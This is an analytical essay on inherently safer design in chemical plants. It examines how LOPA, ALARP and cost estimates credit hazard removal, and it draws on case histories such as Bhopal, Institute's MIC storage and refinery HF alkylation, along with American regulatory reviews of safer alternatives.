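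Suppose a control failure happens 0.1 times a year. Operators miss the alarm one time in 10, an automatic shutdown fails one time in 10, and a relief valve fails one time in 100. The frequency of the accident is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, which just meets a limit of 1 in 100,000. The accident would kill 100 people. With a smaller inventory, it would kill 20, and the expected number of deaths would drop from one per 1,000 years to one per 5,000 years. But if the company's top severity category includes both 20 deaths and 100, the limit and the frequency stay the same, so the analysis gives the same result for both designs.

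Real severity categories can be this broad. In the guide that Bridges and colleagues use to decide when an accident needs a LOPA, category 6 covers damage above $100 million, or any accident that could kill several people. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces draft guidance from November 2000 for IEC 61511, the international standard on automatic safety systems in process plants. The draft has three severity levels. A serious event could badly injure or kill someone, and the top level covers anything at least five times worse, so it would also treat 20 deaths and 100 alike.

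Some of the companies that developed LOPA defined severity by how much material escapes and in what condition, such as whether it is above its boiling point. A smaller inventory then lowers the severity rating only if it moves the release into a lower category. If one category ends at 10 tonnes and the next at 100, cutting a release from 40 tonnes to 8 lowers the rating but cutting it from 90 to 18 does not, though both are fivefold reductions.

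Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations have similar thresholds, applying to sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances. Edwards says companies have no incentive to hold less than those quantities, although he adds that dropping below a threshold may reduce their legal duties.

LOPA gives much better credit to an inherently safer design that makes an accident less likely. The draft guidance lists a typical failure probability of one in 100 for a relief valve, and one in 10,000 or less for a vessel that can withstand more than the highest possible pressure, provided the company inspects and repairs the vessel. Hendershot points out that an analyst can also count an inherently safer change as reducing the frequency of the failure that starts the accident. If the change makes the accident impossible, the analyst can drop that accident from the analysis.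 Practice may differ between companies. *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a post on an automation forum and therefore a weak source, describes some that treat a safer design as eliminating the accident and others that give the design a small chance of failing.

A company that earns this credit may use it to justify having fewer safeguards. Dowell (1999), in *Layer of protection analysis and inherently safer processes*, explains that inherently safer features can reduce the reliability a plant needs from its automatic shutdown system, or eliminate the need for one, which cuts installation and maintenance costs. These savings are a real reason to adopt such features. But if the company removes safeguards until it is back at its risk limit, the calculated risk is about the same as before, and the benefit is mostly lower costs and a simpler plant.

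The draft guidance tells teams to consider inherently safer changes before they add an automatic safety system, but only for accidents whose calculated frequency is above the limit. By then the team is working from a HAZOP, and the route and flowsheet already exist. In the draft's example, a plastic column attached to a reactor could burst if the cooling water failed. The team calculated a frequency of 1 in 10 million a year, which met the company's limit, but still added an automatic steam shut-off because the vessel already had a pressure sensor and the extra protection was cheap.

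Edwards and colleagues quote the 2004 edition of the standard, whose introduction says that an inherently safe process design is usually the best way to achieve safety. But the standard requires companies to consider changing the process only if the analysis calls for a shutdown system of the highest reliability grade, and even then they may consider adding layers of protection instead.

A full quantitative risk assessment has no severity categories and would show the fivefold improvement in the example, but it is hard to finish in time. Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA can now do 99% of the necessary assessments in a tenth of the time. If companies follow that reasoning, few designs will get the longer assessment. It would be cheaper to keep LOPA and either add more severity categories at the top or write the expected number of deaths beside each result.

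Even a full assessment may undervalue preventing a disaster. If it only multiplies deaths by frequency, an accident that kills 100 people once in 100,000 years counts the same as one that kills one person every 1,000 years. Edwards and colleagues think some consequences are too terrible for low likelihood to be an adequate safeguard. Their example is Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where a fire killed 167 people. They think most of the dead would have survived if the living quarters had been on a separate platform connected by a bridge, instead of on top of the production equipment.

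### How far to trust a small number

The comparison of the two designs above assumed that the calculated frequency was right. Bridges and colleagues warn that any single number in a LOPA could be ten times too high or too low. The errors don't necessarily cancel, because the same managers and maintenance staff look after all the safeguards, and if they neglect one, they may neglect the others.

Several companies found that their relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But between 1% and 4% of the time, someone had left a nearby isolation valve closed, which disables the relief valve, even though each isolation valve had a tag showing it was sealed open. The committee for an industry guidebook therefore decided that analysts should assume that relief valves with isolation valves fail one time in 10, unless the site can prove a lower rate. With that number, the accident in the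 example would happen once in 10,000 years and the plant would miss its limit by a factor of ten.

Bridges and colleagues also compare the predicted and actual rates of nuclear meltdowns. They say licensing studies put the chance of a meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year. They count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, a rate more than 500 times higher. They cite no source for the prediction and group reactors of very different designs, so the factor of 500 is rough. They conclude that calculated risks below 1 in 10,000 a year are meaningless in the chemical industry. Those risks would include the limit in the example.

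A smaller inventory is worth more if the safeguards are worse than the analyst thinks. If the accident really happens once in 1,000 years, the conventional design causes an average of one death every ten years and the safer one causes one every fifty. The smaller inventory reduces deaths per accident even if nobody keeps the alarms and valves in working order.

The error can also go the other way. In the experience of Bridges and colleagues, companies tend to overestimate risk and pay for safety systems they don't need. Many teams assume that a vessel will burst once the pressure passes its relief valve's set point, though the manufacturer has tested it at 130% or 150% of that pressure and it probably would not burst below 300%. Such an analysis overstates the risk of a hazardous plant and so makes an inherently safer alternative look better by comparison.

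Analysts can also underestimate what an accident could do. In 2005 a petrol tank at Buncefield in England overflowed, and the explosions and fire engulfed 20 large tanks and cost about £1 billion. Bridges and colleagues think most analysts would have predicted a pool of burning petrol around the tank, because experts believed petrol in the open did not easily explode. Changing the failure rates in their estimates would not have corrected that mistake. Storing less petrol would have limited the damage whether or not anyone had predicted the explosion, though a fuel depot cannot do its job with very little fuel.

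For these reasons, Bridges and colleagues advise companies to trust a LOPA's comparisons between alternatives but not its numbers. This is good advice, but it helps with inherently safer design only if someone has proposed a safer alternative and the severity categories are narrow enough to distinguish it from the original design.

### ALARP before and after construction

The ALARP test should favour removing a hazard, but how strongly depends on when the company applies it. Suppose that removing a hazard is worth 2 million, and that a cost is grossly disproportionate if it exceeds ten times the benefit. The limit is then 20 million.

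| When the company considers the change | Cost of removal | On ordinary commercial grounds | Under ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept stage | 1 million | Worth doing | Required |
| Detailed engineering | 15 million | Not worth doing | Required |
| After construction | 40 million | Not worth doing | Excused |

The difference between making the change early and making it late comes from the cost of rebuilding, not from the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test. ALARP keeps the option open longer than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would. There is also a good reason to excuse the company from making the late change, since it could probably prevent more harm by spending the 40 million on something else.

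Companies have an incentive not to look for alternatives at the concept stage. A company that never looks saves 1 million and keeps the hazard, and when a regulator later asks about it, the company can truthfully answer that removal would cost 40 million. Edwards describes this in the safety reports that operating sites submit under the COMAH regulations. The company has already spent the development money and can show that the cost of a redesign would be grossly disproportionate, so its existing measures pass the test and the improvements it plans are small.

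A regulator can close this gap only by asking for evidence while the plant is still a design. HSE's manual for assessing safety reports, which Edwards and colleagues quote, tells assessors to look particularly for inherent safety at the design stage, when removing hazards is more likely to be reasonably practicable. In 2004 Edwards wrote that nobody enforced such recommendations. By 2015 he and his colleagues saw a growing expectation that companies would record their assessment of inherent safety during early design, and they warned that failing to do so could cause expensive delays. The gap may therefore have narrowed, at least for new plants.

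The 2 million in the example comes from a risk assessment and is what remains after the analyst has counted the safeguards. In the LOPA example, the three safeguards reduced the frequency of the accident by a factor of 10,000, so anyone who then proposes to remove the hazard gets credit only for the last ten-thousandth of the original risk. If the analyst had considered the removal first, it would have eliminated the whole risk and left none for the safeguards to reduce. Edwards complains that there is no reward for removing a hazard that has never caused an accident when the risk assessment already shows that the risk is ALARP. This order of counting is a large part of the reason.

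At the concept stage, the fair comparison is between a design with both the hazard and its safeguards and a design with neither, so removing the hazard saves the full cost of the safeguards. Once the company has installed them, removing the hazard saves only their upkeep.

The result for an existing plant also depends on the assumptions. If the safeguards fail ten times as often as the analyst assumed, which is within the range that Bridges and colleagues consider normal, removing the hazard is worth 20 million and the spending limit rises to 200 million. The company would then have to spend the 40 million. But the benefit shrinks as the plant ages. If the 2 million represents thirty years of lower risk, a plant with fifteen years left would gain only about 1 million.

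### The economic case and its missing data

Edwards's belief that inherently safer plants are cheaper rests mainly on the reasoning that smaller vessels cost less, simpler plants have less equipment, and a company doesn't need to control a hazard it has removed. Industry insiders also told him that equipment for safety, health and the environment makes up 10% to 50% of a conventional plant's capital cost, and that inherently safer designs could cut maintenance costs by 10% and downtime by 20%. They thought companies overlooked the possible savings because they saw this equipment as standard items that every plant needs.

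The range from 10% to 50% is too wide to help with a particular decision. A plant that costs 50 could have safety equipment worth anywhere from 5 to 25, and an inherently safer design would eliminate only part of it. The safer plant in the earlier invented example saved 14. Eliminating safety equipment could easily account for that saving if the equipment was worth 25, but not on its own if it was worth 5.

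His most striking example is a continuous reactor that makes three times as much product as a stirred tank. The tank holds 65,000 times more material and costs more than twice as much as the whole plant around the continuous reactor. But the figures come from a company that specialises in such equipment, and he took them from a university course, not from the accounts of a working plant.

Edwards concedes that plant data have not confirmed the economic advantage of inherently safer design, and writes that nobody can demonstrate it because the estimating methods rely on data from conventional plants. That explains why an estimate made before construction might miss the advantage, but not why there is no evidence afterwards, when the owner knows what the plant cost. Edwards attributes the lack of later evidence to commercial confidentiality, which is plausible but would hide bad results as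 well as good ones.

The other evidence is mixed. The safest of the six routes to methyl methacrylate was also the cheapest to run, but some of Lawrence's costs came from design studies that may have used the same kind of factors that Edwards criticises. One of the oil and gas respondents in Rayner Brown's survey thought that the inherently safer option usually cost more. Edwards accepts that the capital cost may be higher or lower and claims only that the lifetime cost is lower. That claim is reasonable for designs that use fewer and smaller pieces of equipment, but a company would have to work out the cost each time for designs that need stronger vessels or more expensive raw materials.

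Edwards (2003), in *Chemical Engineering*, had already proposed a way to rely less on these estimates. Companies normally look for the highest return among designs that are safe enough, but he wanted them to look for the best performance on safety, health and the environment among designs with an adequate return. In the cost example, the biased estimate gives the safer plant a return of 17% and the conventional plant 19%. A company that chooses the highest return will build the conventional plant, while one that considers 15% adequate will build the safer plant despite the bias. However, investors may not accept a lower return when another company offers a higher one. Edwards calls the paper a personal and subjective view and admits many gaps in his evidence.

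Novelty adds real costs, so an estimator who allows for them is not necessarily prejudiced against safety. A new type of reactor may block or corrode in ways that nobody has seen, and the first company to build one pays to discover these problems. In the cost example, the true cost of the safer plant would have to rise by about 39% to match the conventional one, and an overrun of that size is possible for a plant that no one has built before. Edwards suspects that few companies bought Higee, a compact rotating distillation unit, because they feared fast-spinning machinery. But engineers have plenty of experience with many inherently safer choices, such as packing in distillation towers and smaller storage tanks, so an estimator has little reason to add 20% for them.

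## Plants and technologies where the safer option came late

Case histories record what companies did, whereas cost estimates and risk assessments deal with plants that nobody has built yet. A few case histories are detailed enough to show when a company knew of a safer option, what the change would have cost, and why the owner finally acted.

Published cases are a biased sample. Investigators usually choose a plant because something went wrong there, so the safer option almost always looks late. If a company chose a safer route thirty years ago and has had no accident since, probably nobody wrote about it. Rayner Brown lists the lack of real case studies of success among the reasons companies have not adopted inherently safer design more widely. Cases can show how a delay came about, but not how common delays are or how many plants kept their hazards and ran safely until they closed.

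### Bhopal

On 3 December 1984 about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and highly toxic liquid, escaped from storage at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The National Research Council says the gas killed close to 3,800 people who lived near the plant. Edwards gives 2,000 to 8,000 immediate deaths, depending on the source, and many thousands more in later years.

The plant made the insecticide carbaryl from phosgene, methylamine and naphthol. It reacted the phosgene with the methylamine to make methyl isocyanate (MIC), then reacted the MIC with the naphthol. Reacting the phosgene with the naphthol first, and then adding the methylamine, gives the same product from the same raw materials without making MIC.

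Union Carbide itself had made carbaryl without MIC from 1958 until 1978, when it switched its American production to the MIC route, according to the timeline in the National Research Council's study. The reasons given were higher yields, less waste and fewer corrosion problems. The company was building the Bhopal MIC unit at about the same time, and started it up in 1980.

The company could have used a route at Bhopal that it had already used for twenty years. In the late 1970s, this would have meant a lower yield and more waste and corrosion every year. The Council does not estimate the difference in money. After 1980, it would also have meant abandoning a new unit. The usual advice to look for alternatives early would not have helped, because the company already knew the alternative. To choose it, the company would have had to give the toxicity of MIC more weight than the yield.

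With the older route, the plant would have had no MIC to leak, but it would have kept one of its worst hazards, because both routes use phosgene, which is also very toxic. The older route was also not a general solution, since as far as the Council knows, companies used it only for carbaryl and made the related pesticides with MIC.

A smaller stock at Bhopal would have limited the size of the leak without changing the chemistry. If the plant had held 4 tonnes instead of 40, no more than 4 could have escaped. Stocks of this kind let one unit run while another is down, and Kletz called them convenient but not essential. The company could have cut the stock at any time up to the day of the accident, though production would then have been interrupted more often. Changing to a different route, by contrast, became much more expensive once the plant was built.

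Other companies cut their stocks quickly afterwards. Union Carbide's American plant, at Institute in West Virginia, reduced its bulk shipments of MIC to customers. By June 1985 one of them, DuPont, had developed a process that makes MIC as a gas and feeds it straight into the next reaction. DuPont had worked on making MIC from the same raw material in 1976, according to a Union Carbide review of alternatives from April 1985. DuPont's immediate reason for changing was also commercial, because it could no longer buy MIC in bulk. FMC, another customer that lost its bulk supply, began making its pesticide on the Institute site in 1986, which avoided shipping MIC elsewhere but still depended on the stock there.

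Edwards writes that storage of toxic materials fell drastically across the whole industry. Neither he nor Kletz gives quantities, and the plant at Institute was an exception.

### Bayer CropScience at Institute

The Institute plant made several pesticides that sold in different seasons, and its use of MIC varied from 5,000 to 100,000 pounds a day. To cover these swings, its owners kept up to 200,000 pounds (about 91 tonnes) in stock, the National Research Council reports. That is more than twice what escaped at Bhopal. Union Carbide sold the plant to Rhône-Poulenc in 1986, and it passed to Bayer in the early 2000s.

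| Years | Owner | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Union Carbide | Added equipment to destroy escaping MIC, and other protection | $5 million |
| 1988–1991 | Rhône-Poulenc | Studied ways to make MIC on demand and designed a plant, but did not build it | Not given |
| 1993 | Rhône-Poulenc | Improved leak detection, pumps and piping, and cut production capacity | $50 million |
| 2009–2011 | Bayer | Built smaller underground storage with more protection | $25 million |

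All $80 million went into plants that used the same chemistry. The design that Rhône-Poulenc shelved in December 1991 would have made an intermediate, piped it to each pesticide unit, and turned it into MIC gas there. The company had expected the units to hold 500 to 750 pounds of MIC in total, less than half of one per cent of the stock. The timeline does not include the company's reason for dropping this design. For the alternatives in general, the Council mentions limits of technology, product purity and cost. A 1989 assessment of the DuPont process, which Rhône-Poulenc had also considered, lists the need for a "miracle" among the drawbacks, although DuPont had developed it four years earlier.

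The Council's figures for 1993 are not quite consistent. Its chapter on the plant reports that the project cut MIC capacity by more than 80%, to 22 million pounds a year, but its timeline gives a capacity of 42 million pounds in 1978, which would make the cut about half. These figures are for how much MIC the plant could make in a year, not how much was in the tanks.

In August 2008 a vessel in one of the pesticide units exploded and killed two workers. MIC was not involved in the explosion, but ISHN's *CSB seeks comment on National Academy of Sciences study* reports that a tank that could hold 37,000 pounds of it was less than 80 feet away. Debris hit the shield around the tank. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that debris on a different path could have damaged a vent pipe and released MIC.

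The owners had some reason to trust their add-on protection. The plant had made MIC since 1966, and the Council's timeline lists no death from it there. Between 1989 and 1993 the plant reported 43 leaks, none larger than 10 pounds. Records like this seldom become case histories. Still, the shield that stopped the debris in 2008 was one of the last things between the explosion and the MIC.

A year later Bayer announced that it would cut the maximum stock by 80% and stop storing MIC above ground. This would have left about 40,000 pounds, or 18 tonnes, which is nearly half of what escaped at Bhopal. In 2002 the company had judged a smaller stock feasible but costly, because the pesticide units would sometimes have to wait for MIC and the MIC unit would have to stop and start more often. The cut became easier after American regulators banned one of the pesticides in 2009 and Bayer decided to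 make only aldicarb and carbaryl.

In 2010, after a committee of the House of Representatives had asked about alternatives, Bayer compared its process with four others that make MIC as a gas. The plant used liquid MIC, so all four would have required changes to the carbaryl process. The gas would also have contained different impurities, and Bayer expected to need new registrations for its pesticides. It expected these to take two to three years, if it got them at all, and adapting production to take two to three years as well. Bayer had once run one of the four processes in Germany, but it had closed those plants and no longer had anyone who knew how to operate them. Only the DuPont process looked competitive on manufacturing cost, but Bayer worried about the waste, the by-products and the short life of the catalyst. The company decided to keep its existing process on a smaller scale.

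Most of these obstacles came from approved products that depended on MIC of a particular purity and had little to do with the equipment at Institute. The delay had also left too little time for a new process to pay for itself. In August 2010 Bayer agreed to end production of aldicarb by 2014, so a three-year conversion would have served that product for about a year. If Rhône-Poulenc had begun the same conversion in 1989, the new plant could have run for about fifteen years before the explosion.

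Congress paid $600,000 for the National Research Council to study the alternatives and their costs. The committee did not produce the costs, explaining in its technical summary that a full analysis of a single alternative usually costs several million dollars and that the work had lost much of its value because Bayer was giving up the products. There is therefore no independent figure for what a change would have cost at any stage, only the judgements of companies that decided against it.

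The committee found that no option was best in every respect. Making MIC on demand would have ended the risk of a catastrophic release, but it needed a major redesign and gave a less pure product. Making aldicarb without MIC could also have lowered its purity and exposed workers to more hazardous dust. The existing process put neighbours at greater risk because of the stored MIC, but produced less wastewater. The committee also concluded that none of the owners had ever systematically assessed inherently safer options. Some manufacturers kept no stock, including a Texas plant that in 2012 was making MIC and using it up moments later.

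Residents sued in February 2011 to stop Bayer from restarting MIC production, and a court issued a preliminary injunction. On 18 March Bayer announced that it could no longer restart in time for the growing season and would close the unit. The lawsuit mainly brought forward a closure that Bayer had already planned. In January the company had called some of the pesticides uneconomic and said it would stop production within two years. The explosion, the regulators, the market and the neighbours all contributed to the decision, though it is hard to say how much each mattered, and none of them led the owners to adopt a safer way of making the pesticides.

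### Higee

Distillation normally takes place in a tall tower, where liquid trickles down through trays or packing while vapour rises. Higee replaces the tower with a fast-spinning ring of packing, so the liquid passes through much more quickly and the equipment can be far smaller. ICI invented it and proved that it worked, and it became available in the early 1980s. Edwards says it can cut the inventory by a factor of 1,000, and Kletz says it can halve the capital cost of distillation equipment.

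Around 1991 very few units were in use, even at ICI, and most of them did simpler jobs than distillation, such as stripping a liquid with a gas. In 2004 Edwards still counted very few, mostly in China.

Lock-in doesn't explain Higee's slow adoption well. A company could have chosen Higee for any new plant during preliminary engineering, after the chemists had settled the route, without changing much else in the design. Designers had no accident to learn from, but Higee's lower price was a reason to choose it.

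Kletz partly blamed plant managers for the slow adoption of Higee. They doubted that rotating equipment was reliable, although Higee turns at the speed of a centrifuge, a well-proven machine. He found the reluctance of project engineers understandable, because halving the cost of distillation equipment saves only a few per cent of a project's cost, while an unforeseen fault could delay the whole plant. He had heard a similar view at a nuclear conference, where two speakers thought that electricity companies would not want a small, inherently safer reactor because they preferred known systems with improved features.

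The reluctance can be reasonable for one project but unreasonable for the whole company. Suppose the distillation equipment for a plant costs 6 million and Higee would save 3 million. The project manager sees a 30% chance that it will fail and delay production, at a cost of 15 million. The expected cost of delay is 4.5 million, so the project would lose 1.5 million on average by trying Higee, and the manager orders a tower. But suppose the company will build nine more such plants and will use Higee in them if the first unit works. That adds a 70% chance of saving another 27 million, worth 18.9 million on average, so the company would gain 17.4 million on average by trying Higee.

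Kletz proposed that each large company buy one or two units to gain experience, with the company as a whole covering any unexpected costs. But he noted that companies were reorganising into separate businesses and might no longer have a central department to recommend or pay for a trial. This explanation is persuasive, though Kletz had worked for ICI and gives no interviews or figures to support it.

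Higee would also do less for safety than the factor of 1,000 suggests, because it reduces only the liquid in the equipment it replaces. In Lawrence's estimates for methyl methacrylate, most of the possible deaths came from storage, which Higee would not reduce. Kletz admitted that Higee has more moving parts than a tower, but he thought it safer on balance.

He was sure that Higee would eventually succeed. He expected it to sell first where the savings were larger than usual, such as in equipment made of expensive materials, or where space and height were limited, such as on offshore oil platforms.

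### Hydrofluoric acid in refineries

Refineries use a reaction called alkylation to turn light hydrocarbons into a high-octane ingredient of petrol. About 50 of the roughly 150 American refineries used hydrofluoric acid (HF) as the catalyst in 2019, according to CSB (2019). HF can seriously injure or kill people at 30 parts per million. It vaporises when it leaks, and the cloud can drift into surrounding neighbourhoods.

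The main alternative to HF is sulphuric acid, which other refineries have long used. CSB (2022), a report on a later accident, describes a 1995 comparison of the two by Quest Consultants. In the worst cases studied, HF could reach life-threatening concentrations between 2.2 and 5.2 miles away, depending on the mixture and the protection. Sulphuric acid travelled no further than about 300 feet, because it hardly forms a cloud. It still burns anyone it touches, so switching mainly benefits the neighbours. Refiners have had access to this comparison since 1995, and they had the choice between the two acids long before that.

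Explosions at refineries in Torrance, California, and Superior, Wisconsin, raised the threat of an HF release. In April 2019 CSB wrote to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asking it to update a 1993 study and find out whether the refineries' plans could prevent a catastrophe and whether safer processes were commercially viable. According to the letter, as quoted in Snow's *CSB asks EPA to update HF study in wakes of refinery fires*, companies planned to replace HF at two or more refineries with a solid catalyst or an ionic liquid (a salt that is liquid at the operating temperature and barely evaporates).

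Two months later, on 21 June 2019, a pipe elbow broke in the HF unit of the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery. The elbow, installed around 1973, had been corroded by the acid faster than the pipes around it because its steel contained more nickel and copper. The leak caught fire, three explosions followed, and the unit released more than 5,000 pounds of HF (CSB, 2022). Property damage was about $750 million (Hebden, *Final report into 2019 PES fire released*), and the refinery closed.

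The explosions might have happened even with a different catalyst. The cloud was about 95% propane and 2.5% HF, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, and alkylation with any catalyst involves flammable hydrocarbons. But without HF, the refinery could not have released a cloud of it, and about 117,300 people lived within a mile of the site boundary. An elbow of the right steel would probably have prevented this leak, but the HF would have remained.

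Cost estimates for the change vary widely. Norton Engineering, working for the air quality regulator in the Los Angeles area, estimated that buying and installing a new sulphuric acid unit of 25,000 barrels a day would cost about $110 million. The Torrance refinery disputed this and said converting its own unit would cost about $900 million. Some designers advertised conversions at 40% to 60% of the price of a new sulphuric acid unit, or $44 million to $66 million based on Norton's estimate. CSB doesn't reconcile the estimates. They may cover different work, and the refinery had a reason to prefer a high figure.

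The gap between the two estimates can determine whether conversion is justified. Suppose a large release would do $10 billion of harm and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Over thirty years, removing the HF is worth $30 million, too little to justify either estimated cost on ordinary commercial grounds. Under the British ALARP test, which doesn't apply in the United States, the owner would have to spend up to $300 million if regulators set the limit at ten times the benefit. The refinery would then have to convert if Norton's estimate was right, but could keep its HF if its own was right.

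By October 2022, CSB had identified two American refineries that were moving away from HF, both in Utah. Chevron had tested its own ionic liquid for five years in a small unit at its Salt Lake City refinery. It began converting the main unit in 2017, before the Philadelphia explosion, and by 2022 the new unit was running at commercial scale. Big West Oil was converting its nearby refinery to the same process. The supplier of a similar ionic liquid process said that several refineries in China were using it. CSB does not explain why Chevron moved first. One likely reason is that Chevron had developed the process and could use a working unit to help sell licenses to other refiners.

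Few refineries have converted, although the hazard is present at about 50. CSB also asked EPA to make refineries review their alternatives. CSB was still revising its requests in May 2025, when it replaced one of its Philadelphia recommendations with a newer one (CSB, *Status Change Summary*, 2025).

### Rebuilding after an accident

The loss of a unit may give its owner a second concept stage, since no equipment is left to preserve. The Superior refinery had this chance after its 2018 explosion, but Zehl & Associates (2019), a law firm that takes injury cases and so is not a neutral source, reported that the owner would keep using HF after the rebuild.

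After a fire, a contract manufacturer rebuilt its old chlorine tank because switching to making chlorine on site would have meant a longer shutdown. Edwards notes that a company may never regain a lost share of the market, but he gives no figures for the delay or the lost sales, so nobody can check whether the company was right. If it had already had a finished design for making chlorine on site, the extra delay would have been shorter and it might have chosen differently.

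## What happened where the law required a review of safer alternatives

The owners in these case histories could choose whether to look for a safer process. A few American jurisdictions require companies to look for one, while European regulators have mostly only recommended it.

| Place | Who it applies to | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Contra Costa County (1998) and the City of Richmond (2002), California | Eight refineries and chemical plants | Consider inherently safer options |
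| New Jersey | Plants under the state's Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act | A review of inherently safer technology |
| California (2017) | Refineries | Inherently safer design "to the greatest extent feasible" |
| United States (2024 rule, due to apply from May 2027) | Refineries and chemical plants with the most strictly regulated processes | A review of alternatives; some plants must also adopt a safety measure |
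| Britain | Sites with large quantities of dangerous substances | Guidance recommends inherent safety |

Comparing these places is a weak natural experiment, because few plants are involved and governments did not choose the places at random.

### Contra Costa County

Contra Costa County, near San Francisco, has a high concentration of refineries and chemical plants. It enacted its Industrial Safety Ordinance in 1998, and the City of Richmond adopted the same rules in 2002. Rayner Brown reports that by 2020 the county's ordinance covered three refineries and three chemical plants, and Richmond's covered one of each.

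The county's checklist for these reviews comes from an industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety. Its questions include whether the plant stores as little hazardous material as it can, whether a less toxic material would do, and whether another process could make the same product. Rayner Brown points out that the questions are so broad that the answers depend on what the team already knows. A team at a refinery that has run for decades can answer the question about another process very quickly.

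The county publishes yearly reports on the changes that plants make, such as removing a dead-end pipe (a branch where liquid sits without flowing), replacing carbon steel with a more resistant metal, and installing closed sampling, which lets operators take a sample without exposing the liquid to the air. These changes are useful, but the plants still use the same chemicals and processes. The changes are mostly second-order in Hendershot's terms, and they fit the claim that late changes are incremental. The reports cannot show what the same companies would have done with an early review, because the ordinance applies almost entirely to plants that already existed. But they do make adopted changes public, which few companies do voluntarily, and Rayner Brown based her method for finding safer options on these examples.

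Major accidents at the regulated plants fell between 1999 and 2018, but eight plants have too few accidents to show why. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to amend the federal rules, counts 184 reportable accidents between 2019 and 2023 at 662 refineries and chemical plants nationwide. At roughly that rate, eight plants would average about two accidents every five years. Even if their safety did not change, there would be about a 35% chance of one or none in the next five years, and the county would seem to have at least halved its accidents.

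Accidents were also falling in places without such an ordinance. EPA counted 147 accidents nationwide in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a drop of 45%.

### The pipe at Richmond

On 6 August 2012 a pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, where the city's ordinance had been in force for ten years. Hydrocarbons escaped and caught fire. Nineteen employees nearby avoided serious injury, but about 15,000 residents sought medical treatment because of the smoke.

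Sulphur in the crude oil had corroded the carbon steel pipe. The refinery could have used steel with more chromium, which resists this kind of corrosion. Rayner Brown adds that the crude's sulphur content had gradually risen over the years, which made the corrosion worse. Carbon steel may therefore have been a more reasonable choice when the engineers specified it than it was by 2012.

The hazard grew while the plant was running, so an early review could not have settled the matter. Replacing a pipe is much easier than changing a refinery's chemistry, and a review of an operating plant ought to find such modest, late improvements. Chevron did not replace the pipe in time, despite ten years under the ordinance. The reviews may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many other pipes they led companies to replace. But this failure shows that requiring a company to consider safer options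 does not guarantee that it will adopt even a fairly simple one.

California's 2017 rule for refineries goes further. It requires them to implement inherently safer design "to the greatest extent feasible" and to review damage mechanisms, such as corrosion, in their hazard analyses. The reviews directly address what went wrong at Richmond. The effect of the design requirement depends on what "feasible" means at an existing refinery, where it is usually feasible to replace a pipe but not the process. In 2019 Washington State was drafting a similar rule. One reason its advisory committee gave was that companies with refineries in both states could then follow the same requirements.

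### New Jersey

New Jersey lets companies carry out the review by working through a checklist, holding a separate study, or adding questions about inherent safety to an ordinary hazard analysis such as a HAZOP. Adding them to a HAZOP is convenient, but a HAZOP usually happens too late to change the flowsheet.

In 2019 EPA compared places that required such reviews, including New Jersey, with the country as a whole. It found that their accident rates were no lower and concluded that a national requirement would probably not work. In 2022, after hearing from New Jersey's environment department, EPA noted that the state had only zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries and decided that it could not conclude anything from so few.

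The 2022 reading is better. If a state has one accident this year and two the next, its rate doubles even if nothing changed at its plants. A count of the safer options that companies adopted because of their reviews would be more informative. EPA gives no such count for New Jersey or Contra Costa and calls the data from both limited.

### The federal rule

EPA's Risk Management Program applies to plants that hold more than a set quantity of a listed dangerous substance. In 1995 the agency asked for comments on requiring companies to consider inherently safer technology, but did not require this until January 2017. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) explains that the agency paused key parts of the 2017 rule, and most never took effect. EPA removed the requirement in 2019.

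In March 2024 EPA brought the requirement back in a stronger form. Refineries and chemical plants with processes in the strictest of the program's three levels would have to review safer alternatives. Three groups would also have to assess whether the inherently safer options were practicable: plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, refineries that use hydrofluoric acid (HF) for alkylation, and plants with a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis.

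Plants in these groups would then have to adopt at least one measure. This was the strictest part of the rule, but the measure did not need to be inherently safer. A company could instead add a passive measure, such as a blast wall, or a combination of alarms and procedures that gave as much protection.

EPA gave companies until May 2027 to comply. In March 2025, under a new administration, it announced that it was reconsidering the rule, and in February 2026 it proposed to drop the whole requirement for existing plants and keep a review only for new processes. EPA's *Prepublication Version of RMP Comment Period Extension* (2026) gave the public until 11 May to respond. About 31,000 comments arrived, and in August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule late in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Until EPA issues one, the 2024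 rule and its deadline remain in force.

### Objections to the rule, and replies

In its proposal, EPA repeats most of industry's objections, beginning with cost. The 662 plants in the three groups would spend an estimated $209 million a year on reviews, assessments and the measures they adopted. Their accidents cost an average of $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023, so the rule would have to prevent about 75% of that damage to pay for itself. EPA knows of no data suggesting that the rule would prevent even half.

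The calculation leaves out some kinds of harm, as EPA acknowledges. It also relies on ten years of accidents, which is too short a period to include many disasters. Suppose, hypothetically, that one of these plants has a $10 billion accident once a century. That adds $100 million a year to the expected damage, and the rule would break even if it prevented about 55% of the total. That would still be a large reduction for a rule that plants could satisfy with one measure each, so the cost objection is serious for existing plants.

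EPA also argues that most plants don't need the rule. By its estimate, 72% of the 662 had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023, and most accidents that affected people or property off-site happened at other plants. But the 662 make up only about 6% of registered sites and had 27% of the accidents with off-site effects, about six times as many per plant as the rest. Part of this gap exists because having an accident was one way for a plant to get into the group.

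EPA also cites the fall in accidents since 2014 as evidence that existing prevention programmes work. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) replies that the figures come from before the core of the 2024 rule took effect. That is true, but EPA's point is that accidents fell without the rule. The figures show that plants can improve without a duty to review safer alternatives, but not how much more they would improve with one.

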